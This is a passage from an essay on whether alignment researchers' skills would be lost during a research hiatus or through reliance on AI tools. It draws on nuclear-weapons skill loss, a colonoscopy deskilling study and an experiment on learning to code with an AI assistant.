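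It is also uncertain how many university researchers would carry on. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety research had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. However, applicants are not yet practitioners, and they may lose interest if the jobs and grants disappear. Google DeepMind, one of the main employers of interpretability researchers, was already pulling back from some of this work when the Transformer article appeared.

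Experimental judgement is the part of alignment skill with by far the most practitioners in neighbouring fields. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. That isn't a count of people, and many of these jobs involve little research, but a great many people outside alignment measure the noise between training runs and change one thing at a time. They would keep this part of the skill alive, much as nuclear power keeps some weapons skills alive.

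They would not practise choosing safety questions, so that part of the skill looks the most vulnerable to a hiatus. The evidence that researchers share a skill is also weakest for this part, since the safety researchers who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed with one another only about half the time.

Published papers record only part of what alignment researchers have learned. According to Transformer, AI companies began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described a review process run by policy, communications and legal staff, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. What researchers learn on unpublished projects stays within the company or in the memories of people who know about the work.

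Researchers outside the companies often don't write for academic venues either. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, they say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine-learning papers, or are too busy. Cowan, David and Foray would predict the first reason, but talking can replace writing only while the group lasts.

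Nobody has measured how quickly alignment researchers lose their skills without practice. Most of them trained recently, so they may be more like the recent trainees in skill-decay experiments than Bahrick's former students of Spanish. If so, the average researcher would lose more skill during a hiatus now than during one of the same length in twenty years.

### How the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

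Nearly everyone who works on alignment today would still be alive after a ten-year hiatus. A researcher who is 30 now would turn 65 in 35 years, so alignment researchers would take about as long to die out as MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated for weapons designers. A break shorter than that would disperse the researchers, but the field would survive.

People who have scattered may still be hard to bring back. The shipyard at Barrow had to get help from an American yard only a few years after its own designers had left. Alignment researchers could probably earn more elsewhere, and some would have lost interest. They would also tend to leave all at once, because much of the field relies on a few donors. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The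 same donors pay for training programmes such as MATS, so research and training could stop together if they withdrew.

Alignment researchers have also published far more than weapons designers, who worked in secret. Anyone can read about red-teaming or download the software that draws attribution graphs. But many published results concern closed models that only their developers can run. If a developer deleted one of these models, later researchers could read the paper but not repeat the experiment or practise on the same model.

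A third difference is that alignment research needs no fissile material. Researchers can study a small open model on a single chip, so they could restart much of the work within weeks. But training one of the most capable models in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. So outside researchers depend on companies for access to these models, and a company could refuse it.

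The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that the models alignment researchers study keep changing. A bomb designed in 1945 would still explode today, so a country that recovered the skills of 1945 could build a working weapon. An alignment researcher who recovered all the skills of 2026 in 2036 would know how to study the models of 2026, but not necessarily those of 2036.

Some losses would be harmless, because much of what researchers know about particular models and tools soon goes out of date anyway. After a break, veterans and newcomers would both face unfamiliar systems, so veterans would have less of an advantage than a retired weapons designer looking at an old warhead.

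If AI development continued during a ten-year hiatus in alignment research, the researchers would miss a decade of learning about new systems. No archive could supply that knowledge, because nobody would have acquired it. They would need to catch up on models that might already be running much of the economy. This would not strictly be uninvention, since nobody would have forgotten anything, but it could be worse in practice because people who have lost a skill at least know that somebody once had it.

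If AI development stopped too, this problem would mostly disappear. So a general pause is safer for alignment skills than a pause in alignment research alone.

### When AI systems do the work

People can also lose a skill while the work continues, if AI systems do that work for them. AI agents already do most of the engineering in some alignment experiments. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years.

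MATS also heard that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than junior engineers do, because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed and send it back. Junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. But the experienced engineers developed their judgement by doing the sort of work that AI is taking over. If nobody does that work, it is unclear how new engineers will develop the same judgement.

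Economists have begun to model this problem in other industries. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites several papers in which automating entry-level tasks removes the means by which juniors acquire tacit skill, along with early evidence that firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors.

This kind of loss may be less obvious than a hiatus, because papers and audits would keep appearing, just as weapons designers kept producing calculations during the test pause of 1958 to 1961.

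### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to highlight possible growths. The software was on only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

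The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from about three months before the change with 648 from about three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

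Something other than AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster. The study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to settle this. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers the missing data important and the differences between the patients a major concern.

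Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The software may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or something else may have lowered detection in both groups. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

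If AI was responsible, it may have affected the doctors' attention more than their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Attention might recover within days of removing the software, sooner than lost skill would, but the study did not test this. Scientific American quotes co-author Yuichi Mori as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

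### Learning to code with an assistant

While the endoscopists already had their skill, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI stops people from acquiring one. In this experiment for Anthropic, 52 people who regularly programmed in Python had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, including for complete and correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

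The group with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The assistant also did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing it questions.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging. The typical participant without the assistant had to fix three errors, compared with one for the typical participant who had it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by working through their mistakes.

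Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on what participants asked the assistant for. Seven participants asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Two had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, better programmers may have asked better questions.

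The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no reason to remember the library afterwards. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to have a worse effect, but they didn't test any. They also didn't compare the assistant with a human teacher, whose help might also have spared people some errors they would have learned from.

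Other experiments have had mixed results. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which an AI tutor raised their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm in the exam. In another trial, of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across the population, because the large datasets on AI use don't measure what people can do without it.

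### Do these results apply to researchers?

The tasks in the two main studies resemble parts of alignment work, though neither study is about research. An auditor who reads transcripts for signs of odd behaviour does work similar to an endoscopist's. If software starts highlighting suspicious passages, the auditor may look less carefully at the rest. A newcomer who has an agent run interpretability experiments is more like one of the programmers, and may not encounter the errors from which people learn to distrust a result.

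The studies apply less well to research taste. An endoscopist makes the same kind of judgement many times a day, and the centre can count how many adenomas each doctor finds, whereas a researcher chooses a project a few times a year and may never learn whether another would have been better. AI advice could take years to weaken this skill, and there would be no equivalent of a detection rate to reveal the decline. But researchers have stronger reasons to learn than people paid a flat fee to finish a task, so the way they use AI may be closer to that of the successful participants.

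*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. It suggests that competitions that ban AI filter out people who have let it replace their practice. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers inferred AI use from patterns of practice.

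If that explanation is right, alignment organisations could test for skill loss by occasionally asking people to work without AI, for example when auditing a model with a hidden objective. They would have to make sure people complied. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings.

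Even if AI systems do alignment work better than people, an organisation has a reason to preserve the human skills, because the work includes checking whether AI systems can be trusted. It might reasonably let other skills lapse once machines do the work better. Few people regret that engineers can no longer use a slide rule. Shen and Tamkin make a similar argument about software, where people need to understand code to supervise the AI that writes it. If nobody can audit a model without help from another model, people will have to trust the second model, with no independent way to find out whether they should.
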